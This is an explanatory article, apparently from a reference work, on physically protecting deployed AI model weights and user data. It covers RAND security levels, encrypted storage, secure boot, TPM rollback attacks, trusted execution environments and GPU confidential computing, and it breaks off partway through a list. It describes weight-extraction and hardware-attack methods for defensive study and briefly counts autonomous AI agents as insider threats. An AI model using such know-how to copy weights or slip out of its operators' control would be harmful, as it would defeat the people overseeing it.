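# Physical security of deployed AI models: protecting weights, user data and evaluation results

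## What is protected and where the model sits

Physical security for a deployed AI model means protecting the model and the data that pass through it from people who can touch the hardware or get close to it. A large language model, the kind behind chat assistants, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers produced by training. A computer combines the weights with each new input to work out an answer, a process called inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the size of the largest models as between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. These weights are stored on chips in a particular building, and a person who reaches the chips may be able to bypass protections that exist only in software.

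### The physical container

The physical container is the hardware and packaging around a running model, arranged in nested layers. The innermost layer is the chip package, which holds an accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic, often a graphics processing unit, or GPU) and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that stores the weights while the model runs. The package sits on a circuit board inside a server case, which also contains a general-purpose processor (CPU) with its own memory. The server is in a rack in a locked room.

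Some of these boxes are much easier to open than others. The accelerator shares its package with the HBM, while the CPU's memory sits outside the processor (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST). In most servers the CPU's memory comes on modules that plug into sockets, so a technician can reach it as soon as the lid is off, but reaching the HBM means opening the package. The strongest protection specified so far is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which requires tamper protection for the accelerator, a shielded enclosure for the rack, and, for the building, a selection of the construction rules that the US government applies to rooms for intelligence secrets.

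A software container is a program bundled with the libraries it needs, which the operating system keeps apart from other programs on the same machine. Guo and Tomlinson list "breakout" attacks among the threats to data centres, in which a malicious program escapes from its container and reaches the host machine or the memory of neighbouring containers. Someone with a probe on the circuit board does not need to break out, because only software enforces the separation.

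### What a thief would gain

The container holds four things worth stealing: the model's weights, users' prompts and the model's outputs, the questions and results of confidential tests, and the cryptographic keys that protect the rest.

Weights are valuable because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, meaning which operations happen in which order. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Those models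 are long out of date, but training is still expensive and inference is still cheap by comparison.

In RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare a weight file with a stolen research idea. The idea is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to act on it, whereas the file works immediately and can also reveal some of the ideas used to build it. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) stressed that a thief can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what, and no one can recall the file. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Once a developer publishes a model's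 weights, there is no longer any point in guarding a copy.

Prompts and outputs also need protection because they may contain medical records, source code or legal advice. Prompts often contain more than the user typed, because many systems fetch company documents or database entries and add them before the model answers. A thief who reads the memory of such a server gets those documents and entries too.

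Governments and independent evaluators keep some test questions secret because a developer who has them can train its model on the answers, and a high score then means very little. The most likely thief may therefore be the developer of the model being tested. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be sensitive in themselves. A rival or hostile state could use the test results to learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail, possibly before anyone has fixed them.

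Encryption keys are the smallest assets to protect, and they give access to all the others. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, while a modern encryption key is 32 bytes, about thirty billion times smaller, and fits on a scrap of paper. A thief can sometimes use a key without seeing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key service's policy so that the service will decrypt them for the intruder.

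An attacker can also copy a model without physical access to the hardware. In a distillation attack, as Guo and Tomlinson describe it, the attacker sends the model many queries, collects the answers, and trains a smaller and cheaper model to imitate them. They use "model extraction" as another name for this, which is easy to confuse with physical extraction, the reading of weights out of the hardware or out of signals it gives off. Physical extraction, if fully successful, yields the original weights, while distillation yields an imitation. Locks and sealed cases don't hinder distillation, because the attacker gets the answers through the service's normal interface. The defences are logging, limits on queries, and software that detects suspicious query patterns.

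### Encryption, hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Encryption scrambles data with a key so that only someone who holds the right key can recover it. The readable form is called plaintext, and the scrambled form is called ciphertext.

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's hash with the expected one is therefore a quick way to check that it is the right file.

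The owner of a file signs it with a private key, normally by signing the file's hash, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that this owner signed exactly this file. The program doing the checking might itself be fake, so the checking starts with a root of trust. This is a component, usually in hardware, whose code and keys are meant to be unalterable and which the rest of the machine relies on without further proof. It verifies the first piece of software before that software runs, that software can then verify the next piece, and so on. Anyone who obtains a root of trust's private key can forge its signatures.

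None of these tools changes the fact that an ordinary chip needs both numbers in plaintext to multiply a weight by an input. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on ciphertext, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Security engineers therefore distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (moving between places) and data in use (in memory while a processor works on it). Good encryption for the first two is routine.

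### One model, one server

The route of a set of weights through an ordinary server, without special protection, runs as follows.

1. **Storage.** The weights lie at rest as a file on a disk, or in a store that many servers share. A careful operator keeps only ciphertext there.
2. **The network.** The server fetches the file over an encrypted connection. Still ciphertext.
3. **CPU memory.** The server obtains the key and decrypts the file. The weights are now plaintext, and the operating system can read them. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, a page from a company that sells AI models to businesses, the infrastructure provider in a conventional deployment can read anything in the host's memory.
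4. **The link to the accelerator.** The CPU sends the weights across a connection inside the server case, in plaintext. These data are in transit, even if only for a few centimetres.
5. **HBM.** The weights stay here in plaintext for as long as the model is in service, and the accelerator reads them over and over as it produces its output. Beside them lies the key-value cache, intermediate results that the accelerator has computed from the conversation so far, so user data and weights share the same memory.
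6. **Links to other accelerators.** A large model does not fit on one accelerator, and engineers split it across several, which exchange intermediate results over fast connections within the rack or between racks. In an ordinary machine this traffic is plaintext as well. An eavesdropper here would mostly pick up values derived from users' prompts, though the weights may also cross these links when the system loads the model.

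The answer then travels back through CPU memory and out over an encrypted connection. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not clear the accelerator's memory properly between jobs, the next customer on a shared machine may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

Data become exposed when the server decrypts the model file. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that prevent the machine's operator from accessing data in use, protects much of this data. It has to cover the accelerator too, since Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that prompts, weights and intermediate values all pass through GPU memory. Even then, some data remain unencrypted in the accelerator's cores and memory during computation, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection around both. Sources differ on the links between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want the traffic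 encrypted, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links' security out of scope and treat the accelerators as a single device.

### Three places a model can run

Who counts as an adversary depends on where the server is and whose data are at stake.

In the developer's own data centre, the owner of the weights also runs the machines, so the remaining threats to the weights are outsiders who come in over the network, thieves who get into the building, insiders, suppliers, and states, which can use all of the others. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders alongside employees and contractors. They also warn that attackers, including states, target servers, accelerators and network equipment in the global supply chain to plant backdoors. Weights are sometimes kept outside the data centre; Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still had them on their laptops. User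 data is also exposed to the developer, which operates the machines and can, in an ordinary set-up, read users' prompts.

Three parties have security concerns when a model runs on rented cloud machines. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the cloud company and the users. Users want to keep their prompts from the cloud company and the model's owner. The cloud company wants to show the other two that it cannot see the weights or prompts. It must also protect its machines from customers' malicious code, and protect customers from one another, since several may share a single accelerator. A large cloud company is unlikely to steal a client's model as a matter of policy. More plausible adversaries include a dishonest administrator, an intruder with an administrator's powers, and a government with authority over the company. RAND cautioned that developers will find weights significantly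 harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for domestic operations.

The third case is a model on a customer's premises or device. Businesses want this to keep their data in-house and avoid paying per query. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, publishes a reference design for it in which the developer ships the weights encrypted and a key service releases the key only after checking the customer's hardware and software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a 2026 example, in which the computer maker Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights on customers' systems. The main threat to the weights here is the machine's operator, and NVIDIA writes elsewhere that the biggest risk for model providers is that the owner of the infrastructure steals the weights. The customer's prompts, however, need protection from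 the developer.

NVIDIA presents its design as protecting both the model owner and the customer, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models behind commercial confidential computing exclude physical attacks. This exclusion is a problem when the model runs on the customer's premises, because the customer has unsupervised physical access to the server and can spend months on an attack. Models on phones and robots are also exposed to thieves, who can take the whole device.

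### Attackers and security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. After interviewing about thirty experts, its researchers defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), the people, time and money behind a single operation, and a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Attacker class | One operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
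|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
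| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | The few operations a top state ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these |

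RAND's wording gets more cautious at higher security levels, and at SL5 it says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop the attackers it is meant for. RAND gives example measures for each level, including two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, with confidential computing introduced at SL4. It said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed more about physical, supply-chain and human routes than about ordinary hacking. RAND's list of 38 ways to reach the weights includes seven kinds of unauthorised physical access, from planting a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover.

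Researchers still use the scale as a common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now label the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, so that research ideas can have a parallel scale. Thiergart and colleagues use RAND's description of the top attacker and want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In 2025, Thiergart informally placed most leading laboratories far below that, at SL2 to SL3.

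RAND's attacker classes fit less well when the model runs on a customer's premises. RAND did consider on-premises deployment, but the outside attackers in its first three classes start with no access to the organisation and spend much of their budget getting in. A customer who wants the weights already has physical access to the server. With $10,000, that customer may get further than a gang with $1 million trying to break into a guarded data centre.

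## Weights in storage: encrypted files, secure boot and hardware-held keys

The simplest way to steal a model is to take the device it is stored on, such as a phone, a camera, a vehicle's computer, a drone or a server's disk, and copy the weights file. RAND's list of security controls for weights recommends keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. That isn't possible for a model that has to work on a drone with no connection, so its security depends on how well the drone protects the file.

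Model weights are often stored with no protection. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, unpacked them, and searched for machine-learning libraries and model files. It then measured how random the bytes of each model file looked, because encrypted data look almost perfectly random. Of the 1,468 apps that contained a model, 602 (41%) stored it in readable form. A thief could steal one of those models just by downloading the app and unzipping it.

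Readable models are still easy to find. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files and fragments from Apple's operating systems and found 368 with learned parameters in plaintext. Most came from firmware images that Apple distributes publicly, so extracting them did not require a device. These are mostly small models for jobs like filtering spam texts or predicting battery charge, and Apple may not consider their weights worth hiding.

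### Why encrypting the file is not enough

A phone that runs an encrypted model offline must hold the decryption key. If the key is in the app, anyone who copies the app gets both the key and the model. A developer can encrypt the key with a second key, but the second key must also be on the phone. Sun and colleagues recovered the models from a loan app that had encrypted each one, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. Some commercial face-recognition libraries check a licence before they decrypt anything, but app developers had left the licence file unprotected in the app package. One such licence was in apps from 12 companies.

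Protecting the key is easier for a server in a data centre, because another machine can hold the key and send it over the network after checking the server (see the section on remote attestation). A disk stolen from that server contains only ciphertext. A device that must start without a connection has to store the key itself, where a thief can't copy it.

### A key fixed in the chip

Devices usually keep the hardware key in the processor. This key is a random number unique to each chip, which the manufacturer sets during production, typically by burning microscopic fuses in the silicon. An encryption circuit on the chip can use the key, but software can read only the circuit's output. The device encrypts the model's key with the chip's key and stores the encrypted key next to the model. A thief who removes the storage, or copies it onto an identical phone, can't decrypt anything, because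 the other phone's chip has a different key.

The thief can still attack the chip. Sims's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* describes how researchers in Berlin attacked AMD's built-in trusted platform module (TPM) in 2023. A TPM is the component of a PC that stores keys and releases them under set conditions. The researchers disturbed the processor's supply voltage so that it accepted false information, which let them manipulate its firmware and extract the TPM's secrets. The attack required equipment costing about $200 and hours of access to the machine.

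Running a different program on the device is usually much easier than tampering with the chip. The encryption circuit will decrypt the model for whatever software is running, including the thief's, unless something controls which software can run.

### Secure boot

Secure boot provides that control by running only software that passes the chain of signature checks from the root of trust. This stops a thief from starting the device with an operating system on a USB stick or replacing the boot software on its flash chip.

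Secure boot protects the integrity of stored weights but not their secrecy. Apple ships many of its models on a signed and sealed system volume, and Agyemang and colleagues could still read them. The integrity protection is also incomplete, because the device verifies the seal when it boots and, as far as the researchers could see, doesn't check the weights again when it uses them. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, they made the volume writable with a single command and changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that drives suggestions. This flipped the model's prediction on seven of eight test inputs. Restarting the device restored the original predictions.

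Attackers can also bypass signature checks through debug ports, which engineers use during development to halt a processor and read its memory. Anyone with the right cable can exploit a port left active, so manufacturers disable or lock the ports before shipping, but the locks can fail. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its EPYC server processors that could let an attacker switch on an on-chip debug interface, and a companion bulletin from AMD (2026) lists the same flaw for PC and embedded processors. The attacker must already have high privileges on the machine, which a customer who administers the server has but a passing thief doesn't.

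Old software is a third problem. Its signature stays valid after the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, so a thief can reinstall the version that had the flaw. The standard remedy is a minimum version number that can only go up. The manufacturer can store this number in fuses and burn another fuse with each important update, after which the boot code rejects anything older.

### Sealed storage

Sealing ties the release of a key to the exact software that has started. As a computer boots, each stage calculates the hash of the next and passes it to the TPM, which folds it into a register. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, give the rule:

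new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can only extend a register this way, not write a chosen value to it, so a modified boot loader has no practical way to reproduce the value the original would have left. The device's maker or operating system seals the storage key to the expected value, and the TPM releases the key only if the registers match. An unapproved system may still start, but it can't get the key.

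Microsoft's BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can work this way without a password. This protects the data if a thief moves the disk to another computer or boots other software on the same one. If the TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, though, the thief can attach a probe and read the key as it travels to the processor. Most newer PCs avoid this with a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor.

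The thief can also switch the machine on. The approved software starts, the TPM releases the key, and a flaw in that software can then expose the disk. An attack called YellowKey exploited such a flaw in Windows in May 2026. As iTnews reported in *USB stick opens Windows BitLocker drives in new zero-day*, the attacker restarted the computer into Windows' recovery environment with specially prepared files on a USB stick. Windows replayed a file-system log from the stick, which deleted a settings file, and the recovery environment fell back to a command prompt with the disk already unlocked. Microsoft patched the flaw in June, but in November TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) described another bypass that uses only software shipped with Windows.

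During the YellowKey episode, Microsoft advised also requiring a PIN at startup, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Releases Mitigation for YellowKey BitLocker Bypass CVE-2026-45585 Exploit* (2026). The TPM then withholds the key until someone types the PIN, which is not stored anywhere a thief can read it. This suits a laptop but not a roadside camera, which has to restart on its own after a power cut. It also doesn't protect weights from a customer who owns the device and knows the PIN.

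### Rollback protection and the attack of November 2026

A short PIN is safe only if the device limits guesses. By default, Windows sets the TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes. A six-digit PIN has a million possibilities, so trying all of them would take about 19 years.

The TPM has to keep its count of wrong guesses when the power is off. A firmware TPM has no permanent storage inside the processor, so it encrypts its state and writes it to the flash chip on the motherboard. A thief can't read or edit that ciphertext, but can copy it before guessing and write the copy back afterwards. The old copy is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and restores the earlier count.

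Replay-protected monotonic counters (RPMCs), which are inside the flash chip and should only go up, are meant to prevent this. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key. Whenever the processor saves a new state, it increments the counter. At the next boot it requests the current value, and the flash chip sends a reply authenticated with a key derived from the shared secret. The reply includes a tag from the request so that an attacker can't reuse an old reply. A saved state that doesn't match the counter is out of date, and the processor discards it.

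Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tested nine PCs built between 2015 and 2025. They first tried a plain rollback on each PC, which meant copying the flash chip, changing the TPM's state (for instance by entering a wrong PIN), writing the copy back and checking whether the PC accepted it. They then went beyond the plain rollback on two laptops.

| Systems | Rollback protection | Old flash copy written back | Attack with an added circuit board |
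|---|---|---|---|
| Two AMD desktops (Ryzen 5 3600 and 9600X) | None found | Accepted | Not needed |
| Three Intel machines without RPMC | Apparently a timer-based counter in Intel's own hardware | Rejected | Not tried |
| HP OmniBook 3 (AMD) | RPMC | Rejected | Succeeded |
| Framework Laptop 13 (Intel) | RPMC, Winbond flash chip | Rejected | Succeeded |
| Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro (AMD) and ThinkPad T15 (Intel) | RPMC, Winbond flash chip | Rejected | Not tried, but the researchers expect such systems to be vulnerable |

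The researchers unsoldered the flash chip and put an interposer between it and the motherboard. This small board could observe or alter the traffic between the two, and its main part was a microcontroller that costs about $5.

On the HP laptop, AMD's firmware sent a command to increment the counter but never read it back to check that it had increased. The researchers exploited this by having the interposer block the command and return a success message, so the counter didn't change and the old state still matched.

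Intel's firmware does read the counter back, so the attack on the Framework laptop had to forge the flash chip's reply. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage of the Winbond flash chip, which made the chip output the key that authenticates its replies. With good settings, this took about a second. The key is supposed to change each session, but Intel's firmware sent the chip the same input at every boot, so a leaked key kept working. With that key, the interposer could report any counter value the attacker wanted.

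With the rollback in place, a keyboard emulator typed guesses and restarted the machine whenever they ran out. On the Framework laptop it made 236 guesses at the BitLocker PIN in 6 minutes 55 seconds, or about 34 a minute, which cuts the worst case for six digits from 19 years to 20 days. Without the rollback, this particular laptop allowed a new guess only every two hours, so its own worst case would have been 228 years. On the HP laptop the target was the four-digit Windows login PIN, and the worst case fell from 69 days to 40 hours. Both runs started close to the right PIN, so the 20 days and 40 hours are calculated from the measured speed.

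AMD can repair its part in firmware. According to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026), AMD's bulletin covers some EPYC server chips as well as PC processors and schedules fixes between November 2026 and February 2027. Werling and colleagues warn that the update must also block a return to earlier firmware, or an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable version. Fixing the Winbond flaw probably requires new silicon, and TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* reports that the company has not committed to a fix or a date. In the meantime, a longer PIN helps, since a brute-force search of an eight-digit BitLocker PIN takes up to about six years.

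Once an attacker has the startup PIN, the TPM releases the disk key, and any weights on that disk become readable. The rollback didn't break the encryption or reveal the key in the processor, and the researchers did not extract a model. On a device without a PIN, the count of wrong guesses doesn't matter, but other records may. For example, if a developer licenses a model for a thousand runs and keeps the tally in the TPM's storage, a customer with one of these machines could probably reset the tally to an earlier value, although the researchers did not test that.

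In every brand of flash chip tested, the counter also wraps round to zero after reaching its maximum of about 4.3 billion. The researchers took about four weeks to make a Winbond chip do this. If a manufacturer used such a counter to store the minimum firmware version, a thief with enough time could make every old version acceptable again. The researchers found no product that uses the counter this way.

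It is unclear how far the result extends beyond PCs. The team did not test phones or other devices with ARM processors. Some of those devices rely on a related counter in their storage chips. Earlier researchers have attacked that counter too, including with electromagnetic pulses. Traces in Tesla's version of the open-source boot software coreboot suggest that the company has also used RPMC.

### Decryption in memory

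Even if every step so far works, the device still has to decrypt the weights into memory so that the processor can use them. Sun and colleagues examined this step in the second half of their study. On their own phones, they ran 82 apps that seemed to encrypt their models and used a standard tool to insert code into each app as it ran. The code copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, by which time the app had decrypted the model.

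The researchers could trigger the machine-learning feature in only 29 of the apps, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered 18 models from those 29 apps, or 62%, though the paper reports 66%. Because vendors sell the same encrypted model to many customers, the 18 models were used in 347 apps.

Newer tools do this on a larger scale. DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. The same review reports that techniques for extracting models from memory often work in the laboratory but fail on real apps. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, also counts custom encryption and unusual software frameworks as real obstacles. These obstacles are a bigger problem for someone surveying thousands of apps automatically than for a thief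 who can spend weeks on one valuable model.

Stronger file encryption would not have stopped any of these memory extractions, because the app had already decrypted the weights. Protecting decrypted weights means preventing the rest of the device, including its operating system, from reading the memory that holds them. Even then, the chip's power draw and radio emissions may leak information about the weights.

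## Trusted execution environments: protecting a model while it runs

Switching a machine off may not protect weights that are in its memory as plaintext. In 2008 a team led from Princeton University showed that ordinary memory chips (DRAM) keep most of their contents for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if chilled first. In what became known as a cold-boot attack, the team cut the power to running computers, then either restarted them with a small program of its own or moved the chilled memory modules to another machine. It copied the memory, searched it for keys, and recovered those of several disk-encryption products, including BitLocker.

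A server that runs a language model can hold hundreds of gigabytes of plaintext weights in memory. Encrypting the memory at all times protects the weights from a thief who cuts the power, provided the key never leaves the processor, because the memory modules then hold only ciphertext. Wiping the memory at shutdown doesn't protect against this thief, since a sudden loss of power prevents the wipe.

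### Who no longer has to be trusted

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that the machine's operator and operating system are meant to be unable to read or alter. Continuous memory encryption is one part of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three properties of a TEE. The hardware keeps the region's memory out of reach of the operating system's kernel, switches off debugging features such as breakpoints and counters, and can issue a signed proof of what is running (see the section on remote attestation). Software alone can't provide this isolation, because an administrator who can load a kernel module to enforce a rule can load another to bypass it.

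The main server versions, SEV-SNP from AMD and TDX from Intel, put a whole virtual machine inside the TEE, making it a confidential virtual machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the user of a confidential virtual machine no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system and monitoring tools, cloud employees with full administrator rights, other customers, or the people who run the network and storage.

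The user still has to trust AMD, which makes the chip, writes its security firmware and guards the root keys. The user also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine, since a bug in the inference server can leak data from a TEE just as it would anywhere else, and has to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. A TEE also can't prevent the host from turning the machine off.

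### Inside a confidential virtual machine

When the host starts a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, a small separate processor on the same chip generates a random key for it. This processor loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic between the CPU and main memory. The controller then encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor runs on the ordinary cores and cannot read the key. Two virtual machines that boot from the same image get different keys.

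Whenever a virtual machine pauses, the CPU has to save the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the values in current use. In ordinary virtualisation the hypervisor can read the saved contents, but with SEV-SNP the CPU encrypts them before saving them.

The hypervisor also decides which physical memory each virtual machine gets, so it could swap two encrypted pages, or put back an old copy of one, without decrypting anything. AMD defends against this with the Reverse Map Table, a record of which virtual machine owns each page and where the page belongs. The cores check the table when they access memory, and a mismatch triggers a fault.

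Encryption can also leak patterns. AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under one key. Researchers have used this to infer data by observing encrypted memory from the hypervisor. AMD's current chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a probe on the wires between the CPU and its memory.

### Joining a GPU to it

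A CPU's TEE doesn't extend beyond the chip, but the GPU does most of the computation in AI inference. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100, and continued it in Blackwell (including the B200) and Rubin, the newest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) points out that the GPU's version depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU's protections are of little use.

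The weights travel from the virtual machine to the GPU as follows.

1. **Handshake.** The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key, using a method that is safe even if someone records the whole exchange. The virtual machine also checks that the GPU is genuine.
2. **Bounce buffer.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data and places the ciphertext in a shared area, which the hypervisor can read but not decrypt.
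3. **PCIe.** The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its accelerators.
4. **Protected memory.** The GPU decrypts the data and stores them in a protected region of its own memory.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the encryption used on this route. It mixes a counter into each message, so sending the same data twice gives two different ciphertexts, and it attaches a tag that exposes any change. The receiver keeps its own copy of the counter, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again. The key has to change before the counter runs out, and NVIDIA's white paper describes software that does this automatically. But release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list key rotation as unsupported for Blackwell GPUs in the mode that gives each virtual machine one GPU.

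Newer hardware can encrypt the PCIe link directly and skip the bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all have to support it.

One firewall blocks the CPU from reading the protected region and from accessing most of the GPU's control registers, and another blocks neighbouring GPUs. In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables the hardware debug port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health readings. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) reports that, to stop a cold-boot attack on the GPU itself, the GPU locks its memory during the reset that switches confidential mode on or off and keeps it locked until firmware has wiped it.

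A model that spans several GPUs also sends data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. The largest difference between the GPU generations is whether this traffic is encrypted. On Hopper, eight GPUs can serve one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is plaintext, while Blackwell encrypts it. Vera Rubin extends the TEE to a whole rack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it encrypts data travelling between GPUs and CPUs.

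Outsiders can check only part of this because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the H100's design by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting calls from the closed parts, and comparing the results with patents. Some of NVIDIA's own accounts also conflict. For example, according to an NVIDIA talk, one of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation, but according to the patents, a different one does. This conflict shows how little information outside auditors have, though it doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

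### Whether HBM is encrypted

Sources disagree about whether model weights are encrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Intel's and NVIDIA's features keep weights and user data encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the hardware controls who may read HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext.

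The evidence favours Jain and colleagues, at least for the H100 and B200. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and state that they did not audit any security property. Their list of what confidential mode encrypts covers only copies over PCIe, the command channel to the GPU, and NVLink, not HBM. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100's security directly, write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

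NVIDIA's documents mostly suggest the same. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption engines on the paths into and out of the GPU and never state that HBM is encrypted. However, one sentence in their paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which makes this less clear.

NVIDIA states in its release notes that one Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts the data it exchanges with external memory chips. The entries for Hopper and the B200 contain no such statement. The RTX PRO 6000 has its memory in separate chips on the circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires, whereas the H100 and B200 have HBM inside the package. NVIDIA apparently encrypts GPU memory when the wires are exposed and otherwise relies on the package for protection.

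The question is still open for Rubin. NVIDIA writes that its confidential computing protects GPU memory, but firewalls alone would justify that wording.

The data a physical attacker can get therefore depends on where they place the probe. A probe on PCIe picks up ciphertext, while one on NVLink picks up plaintext from Hopper and ciphertext from Blackwell. HBM holds the weights and the users' conversations in plaintext, but the attacker has to open the package and reach the connections inside while the chip is running, since the memory fades without power. Gu and colleagues put this outside the threat model because the layers are so dense that an attempt would probably destroy the chip. A large model is also split across several GPUs, so one successful attack yields only a share of the weights. However, every copy of the model has the same weights, so an attacker with enough machines can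 keep trying after ruining some.

An attacker may not need to open the package. Because the weights are in plaintext in HBM, a firmware flaw that opens the firewall would expose them directly.

### Scrambling the layout instead

CloakLM, a partial solution proposed by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a stolen copy harder to interpret. It doesn't encrypt HBM, because Jain and colleagues think that would slow every memory access too much.

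Inference software usually stores each layer's weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in the same order every time. An attacker with a raw copy of memory can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and what shape it has. Earlier researchers rebuilt neural networks exactly from recorded PCIe traffic alone. Others copied the contents of HBM from a neighbouring host by altering its driver.

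CloakLM shapes PCIe traffic to reduce the bandwidth available to a thief using the link. It also shuffles the placement of weights within and between layers. Finally, it scatters the physical HBM pages that hold the weights, while keeping the layout orderly for the inference software. Jain and colleagues tested it on LLaMA and Qwen models and report close to normal speed and strong resistance to reconstruction.

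The stolen bytes are still the real weights, though, and the attacker lacks only the page mappings needed to reassemble them. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they exclude any attacker who can read those mappings or who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. This is a serious exclusion on a rented machine, where the cloud company runs the hypervisor. The GPU also needs the mappings to find the weights, and GPUs commonly keep their page tables in their own memory, so a complete dump of HBM might include some of the mappings.

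CloakLM makes more sense when used with confidential computing. The confidential virtual machine could hide the shuffling record from the hypervisor, and the scrambling would add work for someone who had managed to read HBM.

### A complete confidential inference service

A TEE protects a model only if the weights never appear in plaintext outside it. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic designed a service around this requirement. The owner encrypts the weights before they leave its control, and they stay encrypted until they reach a small program inside the TEE called the loader.

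1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts that key with a second key held by a key service, and puts the results in ordinary cloud storage.
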